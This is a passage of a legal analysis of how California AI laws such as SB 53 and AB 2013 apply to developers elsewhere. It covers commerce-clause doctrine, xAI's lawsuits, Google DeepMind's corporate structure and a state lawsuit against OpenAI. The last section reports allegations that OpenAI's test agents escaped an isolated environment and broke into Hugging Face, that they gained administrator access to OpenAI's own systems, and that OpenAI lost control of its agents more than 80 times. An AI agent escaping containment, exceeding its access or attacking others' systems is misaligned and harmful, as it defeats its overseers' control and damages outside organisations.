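| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Let a lower court weigh them |

Six justices thought that courts could weigh the law's burdens against its benefits, and five thought that the groups had alleged a substantial burden. The groups lost because only four justices thought both. An AI company that could show a heavier burden than the pork producers might win a fifth vote, but the Ninth Circuit noted in its 2025 cardroom decision that the Supreme Court had not struck down a law under this test for more than 30 years.

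Chief Justice John Roberts's dissent is the most useful opinion for AI companies. He distinguished the cost of complying with a law from the harm the law does to the national market. Processors cut up each pig and sell the parts to different buyers across the country. According to the groups challenging Proposition 12, most farmers would therefore have to comply with it even if they did not want to sell in California. Roberts thought this went beyond ordinary compliance costs.

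### What remains of the Ninth Circuit's earlier cases

The cardroom operators relied heavily on the art and medical waste decisions. The Ninth Circuit found that the facts differed, so it did not have to overrule either one. The gambling law governed who could run a cardroom in California, whereas the art law had covered sales wholly outside the state and the medical waste had already left it. The state argued that the pork decision had undermined both earlier rulings. The court left that question for a later case but wrote that it had no sound basis for extending the waste decision, especially after the pork case.

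Both rulings therefore still bind trial courts in California. A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit must also follow them unless they are clearly irreconcilable with the pork decision. But their reasoning is now weak, because both relied on *Healy* for a rule that the Supreme Court says is not in *Healy*. They also don't fit easily within the limit that the Court left in place, because the art sellers lived in California and the waste company had a plant in Fresno, so both had a connection with the state. The pending appeal over California's ban on certain drug settlements gives the Ninth Circuit a chance to decide how much of the two rulings is still good law.

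If the Ninth Circuit abandoned both decisions, California could much more easily defend a law requiring developers headquartered in the state to pause training runs for safety tests. The state could also avoid much of the uncertainty by instead forbidding anyone to offer a model in California unless the developer had paused training to test it. Such a law would affect training in Texas, much as Proposition 12 affects how pigs are housed in Iowa, and would treat developers in San Francisco and Seattle alike. But it would not cover a model that the developer kept for its own use.

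### AB 2013, a disclosure law with the same trigger

California has no such testing rule, but it already has a disclosure rule of this kind. AB 2013, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2024, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) to post documentation of their training data on their websites. The duty applies only to systems that are publicly available to Californians (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026), a condition that SB 53 leaves out.

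The documentation is a high-level summary of the training data. It must cover, among other things, where the datasets came from, roughly how much data they contain, whether they include copyrighted works or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. The same duty applies to free and paid services.

AB 2013 applies wherever a model is trained. A developer in Seoul whose chatbot is open to Californians has the same duty to describe its training data as one in San Francisco. The law covers systems released since the beginning of 2022, so it can apply to Stable Diffusion. Getty's training claim in England depended on where the copying took place, which would not matter under AB 2013. However, the California law would only require Stability to describe its training images, not to get permission to use them.

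The law sets no penalty of its own, so the Attorney General would probably have to enforce it by suing under the Unfair Competition Law.

### xAI's challenge

xAI sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company said that its datasets were trade secrets, valuable precisely because they were not public. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) reports that the suit relies on three constitutional amendments. Under the First, xAI objects that the state is compelling it to speak. Under the Fifth, it argues that California is taking its trade secrets without payment. Its claim under the Fourteenth is that the law is too vague about what a developer must publish.

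On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal court in Los Angeles refused to suspend the law while the case continued. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as saying xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing", but a preliminary injunction generally requires a likelihood of success. He found that xAI had relied too much on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

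The ruling meant only that xAI had to comply with the law while it pursued the case. The law firm Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) points out that the ruling did not uphold the law's constitutionality. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

None of the three claims depends on where xAI trains its models. The company's largest clusters are in Tennessee, so it could have argued that California was regulating training in another state. But IAPP does not list the dormant Commerce Clause among the grounds, and the published accounts of the ruling don't mention location.

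xAI did make that argument in Colorado. On April 9, 2026, it challenged a state law that would require developers of AI used in important decisions, such as those about jobs and health care, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. According to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), xAI objected that the law would cover any system affecting a single Colorado resident, wherever the developer had built it. The company also said that complying could require it to redesign or retrain Grok, its chatbot. That complaint would be hard to make about AB 2013, which only requires a description of the training data.

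A ruling on climate disclosure suggests how a California court might treat an objection based on location. A 2023 state law, SB 261, requires companies that do business in California and have annual revenues above $500 million to publish their climate-related financial risks. The law was expected to cover more than 10,000 companies. Business groups complained that complying would take time and money and that the law would expose companies across the country to political pressure.

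In *Chamber of Commerce v. California Air Resources Board* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California dismissed the claim that SB 261 unlawfully regulated commerce outside the state. Judge Otis Wright held that higher compliance costs are not enough to show a substantial burden on interstate commerce, and that the groups challenging the law had not explained how political pressure burdened that commerce. He allowed them to try again with better facts. In rejecting a separate claim, he noted that a company could obey the law by publishing the information, without cutting its emissions.

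The same reasoning would help California defend AB 2013 and the reporting duties in SB 53, but it would not help against xAI's objections about speech and trade secrets. The groups challenging SB 261 have had more success with free speech arguments, and in November 2025 the Ninth Circuit barred the state from enforcing that law while they appealed. The First Amendment is probably a greater threat to AI disclosure laws than the dormant Commerce Clause.

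### Can a developer make a separate model for California?

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who works on AI policy, doubts that the pork case applies to frontier models. He argues that a farmer can build separate pens for pigs whose meat will go to California, but a developer cannot train a separate model for each state. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has stakes in many AI companies, argues similarly. On this view, one large state could decide how developers train the models that everyone uses. By contrast, the Harvard Law Review essay argues that online companies can adjust a product state by state.

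Frazier is right about pre-training. Repeating the imaginary developer's three-month pre-training run for each of the fifty states, one after another, would take twelve and a half years. But whether the developer would need a second run depends on what the state rule requires.

A developer can meet a disclosure duty without a second training run. AB 2013 requires a description of training the developer has already done, which it can publish on one web page for readers in every state. SB 53's transparency reports are similar. The developer may have to keep better records during training, but it can use the same weights everywhere. A required safety test would not normally require a second run either, because the developer could test the model once and sell it throughout the country. If the model failed, the developer might have to train it further, at a cost that would depend on the fault.

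Other rules concern what users see. A state might require a chatbot to tell users that it is not human, or to refuse certain requests from children. A developer can often comply by adding instructions or filters for users in that state. In March 2023, for example, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service about four weeks later with more privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and an age check, none of which required training an Italian model from scratch.

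Some rules fall between these cases because they require a change to the model's weights but not to its pre-training. The developer could train a copy of the finished weights further to satisfy California and send Californian users to that version. The extra training might take days or weeks, and the developer would then have to test and maintain two versions. This is possible, though it would be expensive if many states imposed their own rules.

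Frazier's argument is most persuasive against a rule about pre-training itself. If California banned the sale of any model trained on pirated books, a developer would have to train without those books, stay out of California or pay for a second full training run, because it could not reliably remove everything a model had learned from them. It would most likely train without them, and users in Ohio would then also get a model trained to comply with California's rule.

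That would not automatically make the rule unconstitutional. The pork producers had made nearly the same complaint, because a single pig also ends up in many states. In a part of the opinion that four justices joined, Gorsuch replied that the producers could give all their pigs more space, keep the California supply separate, or leave the California market. A developer might lack the second option, but the four justices did not treat it as essential. They relied on a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland law that barred oil producers from running gas stations in the state. Under that law, Exxon had to give up either producing oil or its Maryland stations.

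Still, Roberts's dissent has more force if a developer cannot offer separate versions of a model in California and elsewhere. The four justices suggested that at least some farmers might find it worthwhile to keep pigs for buyers outside California in the old crates. If no developer could make a similar separation, a court would be more likely to find a substantial burden. It would then have to weigh that burden against the benefits to Californians, and a rule that plausibly reduced the risk of a biological attack might do well in that comparison.

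California's position would be weakest if another state imposed the opposite rule. In 1959, the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law that required trucks to use an unusual mudguard. A driver arriving from a state with a different standard might need two to four hours to change mudguards. An AI company could argue that it faces the same problem because it can't change a model's pre-training at the state line. The Ninth Circuit accepts that inconsistent state rules can substantially burden activities that are inherently national. But the developer would need to show a real conflict, and there is none when one state requires disclosure and another simply doesn't require it.

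Disclosure, however, can expose a developer's trade secrets outside California. Once xAI posts a description of its training data for Californians, its competitors in London and Beijing can read it too. A farmer can keep pork for California separate, but a company cannot publish a trade secret in one state and keep it secret elsewhere. xAI bases its Fifth Amendment claim on this harm. The claim concerns what the state is taking from the company, not where the company trained its model.

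### Federal action against state AI laws

President Trump's order of December 11, 2025, which led to the Justice Department's task force on state AI laws, also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that the administration considers too burdensome. The order mentions laws that force developers to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment, which would include AB 2013 if xAI's argument is right. It also threatens to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws.

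According to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, Attorney General Pam Bondi's memo creating the task force gave two grounds for suing besides interstate commerce: a state law might conflict with existing federal rules or be illegal for some other reason. Under the pork decision, a lawsuit based on interstate commerce would have to show more than a practical effect on training outside California. A claim of conflict would be difficult without a federal AI statute.

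Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) contrasts the order with federal airline deregulation, in which Congress expressly barred states from regulating fares and routes. The president has so far sought similar uniformity through lawsuits and coordination within the executive branch.

The Justice Department joined xAI's case against Colorado on April 24, 2026, but it objected mainly to unequal treatment, not to the law's geographic reach. CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law* reports that the department relied on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, objecting that the law required companies to prevent unintended discrimination while permitting some discrimination intended to promote diversity. That argument would not work against AB 2013 or SB 53, which regulate different things. The department does not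 appear to have sued California over either law.

Congress could settle the matter, as Gorsuch pointed out to the pork producers, who had repeatedly failed to persuade it to help them. Opponents of state AI laws have had similar trouble. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and an attempt to put preemption into the annual defence bill failed that December. The White House published a framework for national AI legislation in March 2026, but no general preemption bill appears to have become law.

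Some members of Congress want to protect the states' role. Six days after Trump signed the order, Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill to stop federal agencies from spending money to carry it out, as Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026) reports. The bill does not appear to have passed either.

The effect of any preemption law on California would depend on its wording. Congress might bar states from regulating how companies develop models but let states regulate products offered to their residents. California would then defend AB 2013 as a condition on offering a product to Californians. xAI could answer that everything AB 2013 requires it to publish concerns how it developed the model.

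## Google DeepMind: a London laboratory with a California parent

SB 53's main duties fall on the company that trained a frontier model or initiated the training. At Google, that company is hard to identify. Google formed Google DeepMind, a research organisation, in 2023 by combining its Google Brain team with DeepMind, a London laboratory it had bought in 2014. But a statute places duties on legal persons, and different companies in the group may employ the researchers, own the chips and deal with the customers.

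### Which company does what

The British company is DeepMind Technologies Limited, whose *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 describes its business as research and development for other companies in the Alphabet group, which paid it £1,325 million that year. Companies House's *Persons with significant control*, part of the UK company register, lists another British company, DeepMind Holdings, as holding at least 75% of the votes. Google LLC, which runs Google's business from Mountain View, is higher in the ownership chain, and Alphabet is at the top.

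Other Alphabet companies employ DeepMind Technologies' workforce, and they charged it £1,012 million for staff and related costs in 2024. Its directors say the combination with Google Brain did not affect the company's operations, which suggests that Google reorganised its teams without moving them into a single company.

DeepMind Technologies also owns almost no equipment. At the end of 2024, its only physical assets were furniture and fixtures with a book value of £176,000. The operations it controls used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of energy that year, an amount OpenAI's Abilene site would use in about nine hours at full power. That is too little to train a frontier model, so any large training run must have used chips elsewhere. The blogger thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google trained that model, its newest flagship, on TPUs, which are AI chips Google designs.

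| Activity | Company responsible | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Employing the researchers | Other Alphabet companies | Which ones |
| Ordering and running the training | Not public | Whether Google LLC, DeepMind Technologies or both count as the trainer |
| Owning the finished models | Probably Google LLC | The terms of the group's research contracts |
| Publishing the safety framework and model cards | "Google DeepMind" | Which company is legally responsible for them |
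| Contracting with users | Google LLC in the United States, Google Ireland in most of Europe | Little, because Google's terms of service name the provider |

The entry on ownership is an inference. DeepMind Technologies records revenue on the basis that its customers receive the benefit of its research as it does the work, which suggests that they own the results. Its balance sheet lists no models, but the company expenses research spending immediately, so a model wouldn't appear there even if the company owned it.

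On this evidence, Google LLC is the company in the group most likely to be the frontier developer. If its managers ordered a training run on Google's chips, Google initiated the training, even if people in London did most of the work. The office of the Governor of California (2025) counted Google among "California-based companies" when it announced SB 53.

Google's models must also pass the threshold of 10^26 operations. The Carnegie Endowment reported that in October 2025 outside analysts thought only a few models had done so, including some from OpenAI and xAI, but expected other large developers to follow soon. Gemini 4 Argon, released a year later, has very probably passed it.

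### The documents Google has published

Unlike Anthropic, Google doesn't appear to have published a separate document on how it complies with SB 53. The nearest equivalent is Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (current version April 17, 2026). It sets out levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to automate the work of any AI research team at Google, and the tests and security measures that go with them. Google promises to assess each new frontier model against these levels before its first external deployment, with a possible exception for small, low-risk releases.

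The framework treats Google as one organisation. It defines an external deployment as a release to "entities outside of Google" and an internal deployment as a release restricted to Google employees. Under these definitions, a model that researchers in London share with engineers in Mountain View has not been deployed externally, even if two separate companies are involved.

The governance section says only that Google has a comprehensive structure, allocates responsibilities across the organisation and conducts legal, compliance and safety reviews. It does not identify the company or the officer who makes the final decision. The newsletter frontierrisk calls the section "thin" in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticises five leading developers, including Google DeepMind, for frameworks that sometimes lack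 clear decision authority.

This vagueness could complicate enforcement, because the Attorney General would have to decide which company had promised to follow the framework before seeking a penalty for a breach. He could sue both Google LLC and DeepMind Technologies. Google would find it awkward to argue that the framework belonged to neither, because then no company in the group would have met the duty to publish one.

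SB 53 accepts a model card as a transparency report if it contains the required information. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon, and its separate *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the company's tests in more detail. By contrast, Fortune (2025) reported that Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, which critics said broke its voluntary commitments. If a large frontier developer did the same today with a model above the threshold, it could face a civil penalty.

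### How the affiliate rule works

The California Legislature defines an affiliate as a person that controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with another person, directly or through intermediaries. Alphabet, Google LLC, DeepMind Holdings and DeepMind Technologies are therefore affiliates of one another.

SB 53 uses the term only to decide whether a frontier developer is large. A laboratory with no revenue of its own is large if its parent took in more than $500 million the year before. Without this rule, a group could avoid the safety framework, the summaries of internal use and the civil penalties by putting its researchers in a company without income. DeepMind Technologies would probably qualify as large even without its parent's revenue, because its own revenue of £1,325 million was worth about $1.7 billion and the definition does not exclude sales within a corporate group.

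But a company does not become a frontier developer by being affiliated with one. The state counts the parent's revenue when it classifies the subsidiary, but the subsidiary's training does not impose duties on the parent.

### A model trained in London and offered from California

Suppose the imaginary developer's London subsidiary chooses, starts and completes a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the threshold. Its parent in San Francisco has no part in the decision but then offers the model to users through its app.

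The London subsidiary is a large frontier developer under SB 53 because of its parent's revenue, so it has all the duties of one. The parent has the customers and the California office but none of those duties. Even the law's ban on false statements would not apply to the parent, although California's general false advertising law might.

It is harder to say who must publish the transparency report. The report is due when a frontier developer makes a model available to a "third party", and SB 53 does not specify whether a parent company is one.

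If it is, the subsidiary deploys the model when it gives the weights to the parent for commercial use. The report would be due then, perhaps weeks before the public release. A transfer mainly for testing would not count as deployment.

If the parent is not a third party, the transfer is not a deployment. The parent later makes the model available to the public, but it has no duty to report because it isn't a frontier developer. Nobody would have to publish anything unless a court decided that the subsidiary was reaching the public through its parent.

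The text gives some support to treating the parent as a third party, since the legislature grouped affiliates together when it counted revenue but not when it defined deployment. But this reading has an odd effect on internal use. If the parent's engineers used an unreleased model to write software, the subsidiary would have deployed it and would have to publish a transparency report on a model that no outsider could use. The confidential summaries might also omit the parent's use.

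No court has ruled on the point, but the better reading treats the parent's staff as internal users and the parent's app as the subsidiary's way of making its model available to the public. The subsidiary would then have to publish the report by the public release. This reading fits the instruction to construe SB 53 liberally and matches how Google defines internal and external deployment.

California would still have to justify applying the law to a British company that trained a model outside the United States. The state could point to the company's California parent and the model's Californian users. The subsidiary could rely on the presumption against extraterritoriality and argue that regulating foreign companies is mainly a matter for the federal government. Courts examine state laws more closely when they burden foreign commerce than when they burden only interstate commerce.

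California's case is much stronger if executives in San Francisco ordered the training run in London. In that case, the parent initiated the training and the subsidiary carried it out, so both are large frontier developers. The parent clearly deploys the model when it opens the app to the public, and California can enforce the duty against a company in San Francisco. SB 53 doesn't specify whether two developers can share a framework, but one document that names both companies and covers both companies' models should be enough.

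### Splitting a training run between two companies

A group can also divide the training itself. The London subsidiary might pre-train the model and the California parent might then do the reinforcement learning. As with the start-up that fine-tunes a Chinese model, it isn't clear whether the parent must count the subsidiary's computation.

The table shows why this matters. It assumes that the parent did not order the subsidiary's work.

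| London pre-training, operations | California reinforcement learning, operations | Covered if each company counts only its own work | Covered if the second company also counts the original run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | None | London | London |
| 2 × 10^26 | 0.5 × 10^26 | London | London and California |
| 0.8 × 10^26 | 0.5 × 10^26 | Neither | California |

In the last example, the finished model was trained with 1.3 × 10^26 operations, which makes it a frontier model. But a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power, and neither company has passed the threshold alone. SB 53 combines affiliates' revenues but has no similar rule for their computing power.

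The state has two good replies. The counting rule adds later modifications to the original training run, and it doesn't require the same company to perform both. If executives at the parent planned both stages from the start, the parent also arguably initiated the whole training process, intending to use all 1.3 × 10^26 operations. A corporate group that split a run only to stay below the threshold would probably lose, but a parent that decided a year later to improve its subsidiary's model would have a better case.

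### When a parent answers for its subsidiary

A company is not normally liable for what its subsidiary does. The leading federal case is *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), about a chemical plant in Michigan that had polluted the soil and groundwater. Under a federal statute, anyone who had operated such a plant at the time of the pollution was liable for the cleanup costs. A subsidiary of the food company CPC International, later renamed Bestfoods, had owned the plant from 1965 to 1972, and the government wanted the parent to pay.

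The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the parent could be liable if a court had grounds to disregard the separation between the companies, or for its own conduct if it had itself operated the plant. To have operated the plant, the parent had to have managed work connected with the pollution, and supervising the subsidiary in the usual way was not enough.

Many people hold posts at both a parent company and its subsidiary, and courts presume that they are acting for the subsidiary when they make its decisions. But one CPC employee with no post at the subsidiary had played a prominent part in the subsidiary's environmental affairs, so the justices sent the case back for a lower court to examine his role.

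*Bestfoods* concerned a pollution statute, so it would guide but not bind a court interpreting SB 53. Still, its approach fits the word "initiated" well. If someone who works only for the parent orders a training run, the parent has initiated it, and the state doesn't need to hold the parent responsible for the subsidiary's acts. At Google DeepMind, it may be hard to tell which company a person is acting for. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, works in London but was not one of DeepMind Technologies' two directors in 2024. If he approved a training run, a court would need internal documents to decide which company he was acting for.

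California also has an alter ego rule, which lets a court treat two companies as one. The court must find both that the companies share such a unity of interest and ownership that they are not really separate, and that treating them as separate would be unfair. Courts look for signs such as mixed funds, shared staff, neglected formalities and too little capital. In a 2000 case about a Canadian company and its California mining subsidiary, a California appeals court held that difficulty in collecting a debt was not unfair enough by itself.

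The state could cite in its favor that DeepMind Technologies gets its customers and workforce from the group, and that Google LLC has promised in writing to support it financially. But the company has audited accounts and charges a profit margin on its work. At the end of 2024 it had net assets of £556 million, enough to pay hundreds of penalties at SB 53's maximum of $1 million. The state would therefore struggle to show that limiting its claim to this company was unfair.

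A California court might also apply English law to the question, because DeepMind Technologies is an English company. English law is stricter, because the UK Supreme Court in 2013 limited the comparable rule to people who deliberately use a company they control to evade an existing legal duty.

### Can California demand records held in London?

SB 53 does not give California the power to inspect a developer's files. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years, but the law doesn't specify where. To see that information, the Attorney General would have to use his general power to subpoena documents in an investigation, or request them in a lawsuit.

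American courts can order a company to produce documents under its control, wherever they are. A parent usually controls the records of a wholly owned subsidiary, because it can demand them. Google may find it even easier to produce DeepMind's records, since employees in Mountain View can presumably open many of the same files as their colleagues in London. California would therefore be wise to address its demand to Google LLC. If it subpoenaed only DeepMind Technologies, it would first have to show that a California court had jurisdiction over that company, which has no branches outside the UK.

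The Hague Evidence Convention is a treaty that lets courts request evidence through foreign authorities. In 1987, the U.S. Supreme Court held that American courts do not have to use the treaty first and can order a foreign company within their jurisdiction to produce documents directly, though they should take account of the other country's interests.

The British government could object under the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, which allows ministers to forbid people in the UK to comply with some foreign demands for commercial documents, for instance if a demand would harm national security. Ministers have rarely used such powers and seem unlikely to use them against a routine request for safety tests. Data protection law also restricts sending employees' personal information abroad. It has exceptions for legal claims, but Google might still have to remove some names before handing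 over the records.

### Are the London staff covered employees?

SB 53 defines a covered employee by the person's job and doesn't mention where the person works. A researcher in London who tests whether Gemini can help someone make a biological weapon seems to fit the definition.

Google could reply that a different Alphabet company employs her. SB 53 binds frontier developers and is most naturally read as protecting their own employees. But it forbids a developer to retaliate against "a covered employee" without saying that the developer must be the employer, so she has a reasonable argument if Google LLC directs her work and has her dismissed through a British affiliate.

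An employee should keep her protection after a move within the group if her job stays the same. According to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), a Russian news report based on one by Quartz, Google decided to move 90 people who assess Gemini's risks out of Google DeepMind and into Global Affairs, its lobbying and public policy department. Several of them worried about losing independence and access to the model's developers. Helen King, the vice president who leads the team, said its work, access and headcount would not change. If so, the same people would remain responsible for assessing catastrophic risks.

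Her location is a bigger problem. Google would cite *Sullivan*, the Oracle overtime case. If managers in California decided to dismiss her, she could give the same answer as the security engineer in Texas. If a manager in London dismissed her without involving anyone in California, very little would connect her claim to the state.

She would still have protection under the UK's Employment Rights Act 1996, which covers workers who reasonably believe they are disclosing certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger in the public interest, including dangers outside the UK. Telling her employer is the simplest way to qualify. She could also report to certain British regulators, but California's Attorney General is not among them. To be protected when writing to him, she would have to meet stricter conditions, such as having first raised the problem internally or reasonably fearing reprisals. SB 53 makes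 reporting to him straightforward for a colleague in Mountain View.

### What UK law requires

The UK has no equivalent of SB 53. A laboratory in London does not need a licence to train a frontier model, and no British statute requires it to publish a safety framework or report the risks of using a model internally. The government's AI Security Institute tests models from leading developers, but it depends on their cooperation. At a 2024 summit in Seoul that the UK co-hosted with South Korea, Google and other developers promised to publish safety frameworks, but that promise was voluntary.

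DeepMind Technologies must instead follow laws that apply to British companies generally. It has to publish accounts and report its energy use. Its directors must promote the company's success while considering, among other things, its employees' interests and its effect on the community, but this duty does not require them to test AI models.

How data protection law applies to the information a laboratory uses also depends on which organisation is responsible. In 2017, the UK's data protection regulator found that a London hospital trust had broken the law when it gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test a medical app. The regulator made its finding against the trust, which was legally in charge of the data.

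A UK law from 2021 also lets ministers review and block takeovers that threaten national security, and it requires buyers of certain AI companies to get approval first. The law came too late to apply to Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, but it could apply if Google sold the company.

These laws would not stop a London laboratory from sending California a safety report, so it could normally comply with both systems. But Britain has no equivalent of SB 53, so a group that successfully moved its training decisions from San Francisco to London would escape the California law without taking on similar duties in Britain.

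### xAI: California offices and a Texas parent

Unlike Google, which has a parent in California and a laboratory abroad, xAI has offices in Palo Alto and a parent, SpaceX, in Texas. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. Two months later, the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) still appeared under xAI's name and referred to a safety framework that xAI had published in 2025. The business is now called SpaceXAI, but that name does not show whether it is still a separate company.

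If xAI remains a separate company that trains its own models, it is the frontier developer, and SpaceX's revenue counts when California decides whether xAI is a large one. SpaceX would have duties only if it also trained a model or initiated the training. Elon Musk runs both businesses, so a court following *Bestfoods* would start by presuming that he acts for xAI when he approves its training runs. An order from a SpaceX executive with no post at xAI would be better evidence that SpaceX initiated a run.

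California courts would then have general jurisdiction over xAI only if its officers direct it from Palo Alto.

If SpaceX has instead absorbed xAI, the frontier developer is SpaceX. It would still meet SB 53's definition, because its models, computing power and revenue would be the same. But its nerve center is in Texas, so California would probably have no general jurisdiction over it, even if the entire AI staff stayed in Palo Alto.

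California could still rely on specific jurisdiction for violations connected with the Palo Alto office. If staff there trained a model and failed to prepare a required report, the claim would arise from the company's work in the state. SpaceX also builds rockets near Los Angeles. That factory would not help establish specific jurisdiction over an AI claim, which has nothing to do with rockets, but the state could collect a penalty from the property if it won.

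## California's lawsuit against OpenAI over its testing

California can sue OpenAI more easily than DeepMind Technologies or SpaceXAI because OpenAI's senior officers run it from San Francisco. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company in the city's Superior Court over how it develops and tests its models. Other states had already sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on users, but this case mainly concerns experiments inside the company. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the case as the first suit by a state over a series of cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents, AI systems that work through long tasks without a person directing each step.

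### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models in an isolated computing environment. One of them was unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Agents running on the models got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The state alleges that about 700 agents took part over about two and a half days, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

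OpenAI agrees that the attack happened and has called it a "warning shot", but it disagrees with the state about who was to blame. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, in its view, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and still tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

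*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also alleges OpenAI ignored obvious signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the attack. The state accuses OpenAI of deliberately leaving out or removing the safeguards its public models have when it trains and experiments with new ones. A developer has a reason to do that, because it can't measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to try. But without those safeguards, it matters much more that the test environment is isolated.

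OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is the best-known number in the complaint. IBTimes UK points out that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta's office has blurred this distinction by calling the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", a phrase quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The complaint describes some of the other incidents, alleging that in June 2026 OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites, and that agents also gained administrator-level access to some of OpenAI's own critical systems.

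OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that since July the company had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. But Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

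No court has ruled on any of the allegations. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a lawsuit, so OpenAI's response was not due before mid-December. Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter later that week, but there appear to have been no further filings by late November.

### Unfair competition

The state's first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about the safety of its testing and of allowing agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. To prove deception, he has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead the public, but he doesn't have to show that any customer relied on them.

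OpenAI might reply that it was describing its research, not advertising a product. Nike made a similar argument when a San Francisco activist sued it over its public statements about working conditions in the Asian factories that made its shoes. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court held 4–3 that these statements were commercial speech because Nike had made them to protect its sales, so the law against unfair competition could apply to them. The parties later settled, so no court decided whether Nike had told the truth.

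The Nike case helps California because Nike's factories were in Asia and its headquarters were in Oregon. But customers could buy Nike's shoes, and one of the models in OpenAI's July test was unreleased. Bonta would have to argue that assurances about safe testing help OpenAI sell its other products.

### Public nuisance

A public nuisance interferes with a community's health, comfort or use of property. A typical example is a factory whose smoke drifts over a town. The interference must be substantial and unreasonable, and judging this usually involves weighing the harm against the activity's social value. California argues that the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the value of unsafe testing.

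California courts have applied this law to companies based elsewhere. In 2017, an appeals court held three companies headquartered outside the state liable for lead paint in California houses, because they or their predecessors had promoted it for use inside homes while knowing that it was dangerous.

OpenAI can point out that the paint in the paint case was still there, while the attack on Hugging Face ended within days. Much of the state's case concerns attacks that have not happened yet. Courts can order a company to prevent a nuisance, but they want convincing evidence that one is likely. The 80 losses of control may provide it, depending on how serious they were. Some courts have also refused to extend nuisance law to new subjects. In 2021, the Oklahoma Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, partly because nuisance law had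 traditionally dealt with crimes and the use of property.

### The orders and money the state wants

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to obey the law and to develop and test its models safely. He is also asking for the return of money people lost through OpenAI's practices, any profits it made from those practices, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation and both named defendants had to pay, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The state could get far more by counting misleading statements. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, based on the number of misleading marketing communications about its pelvic implants. OpenAI may have made far fewer statements about testing, so the order to change its practices is probably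 the more important remedy.

Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) that discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, could also produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement could keep much of that evidence private.

### Where the alleged conduct took place

News reports on the complaint don't identify the data centers where the agents ran. OpenAI's largest site is in Texas, but a test like this needs far fewer chips than a large training run, so it could take place almost anywhere. As the table shows, most of the state's case would be the same if every chip had been in Texas. The table's locations are inferred from where OpenAI operates and have not been established by a court.

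| Alleged conduct | Where it probably happened | Does the location of the chips matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading the public about testing | San Francisco, and wherever people read the statements | No |
| Testing dangerous models without enough oversight | San Francisco, where the company is managed, and the data centers used for the test | Somewhat |
| Disrupting other organisations | Wherever their systems and users are | No |
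| Withholding information from the state | San Francisco and Sacramento | No |

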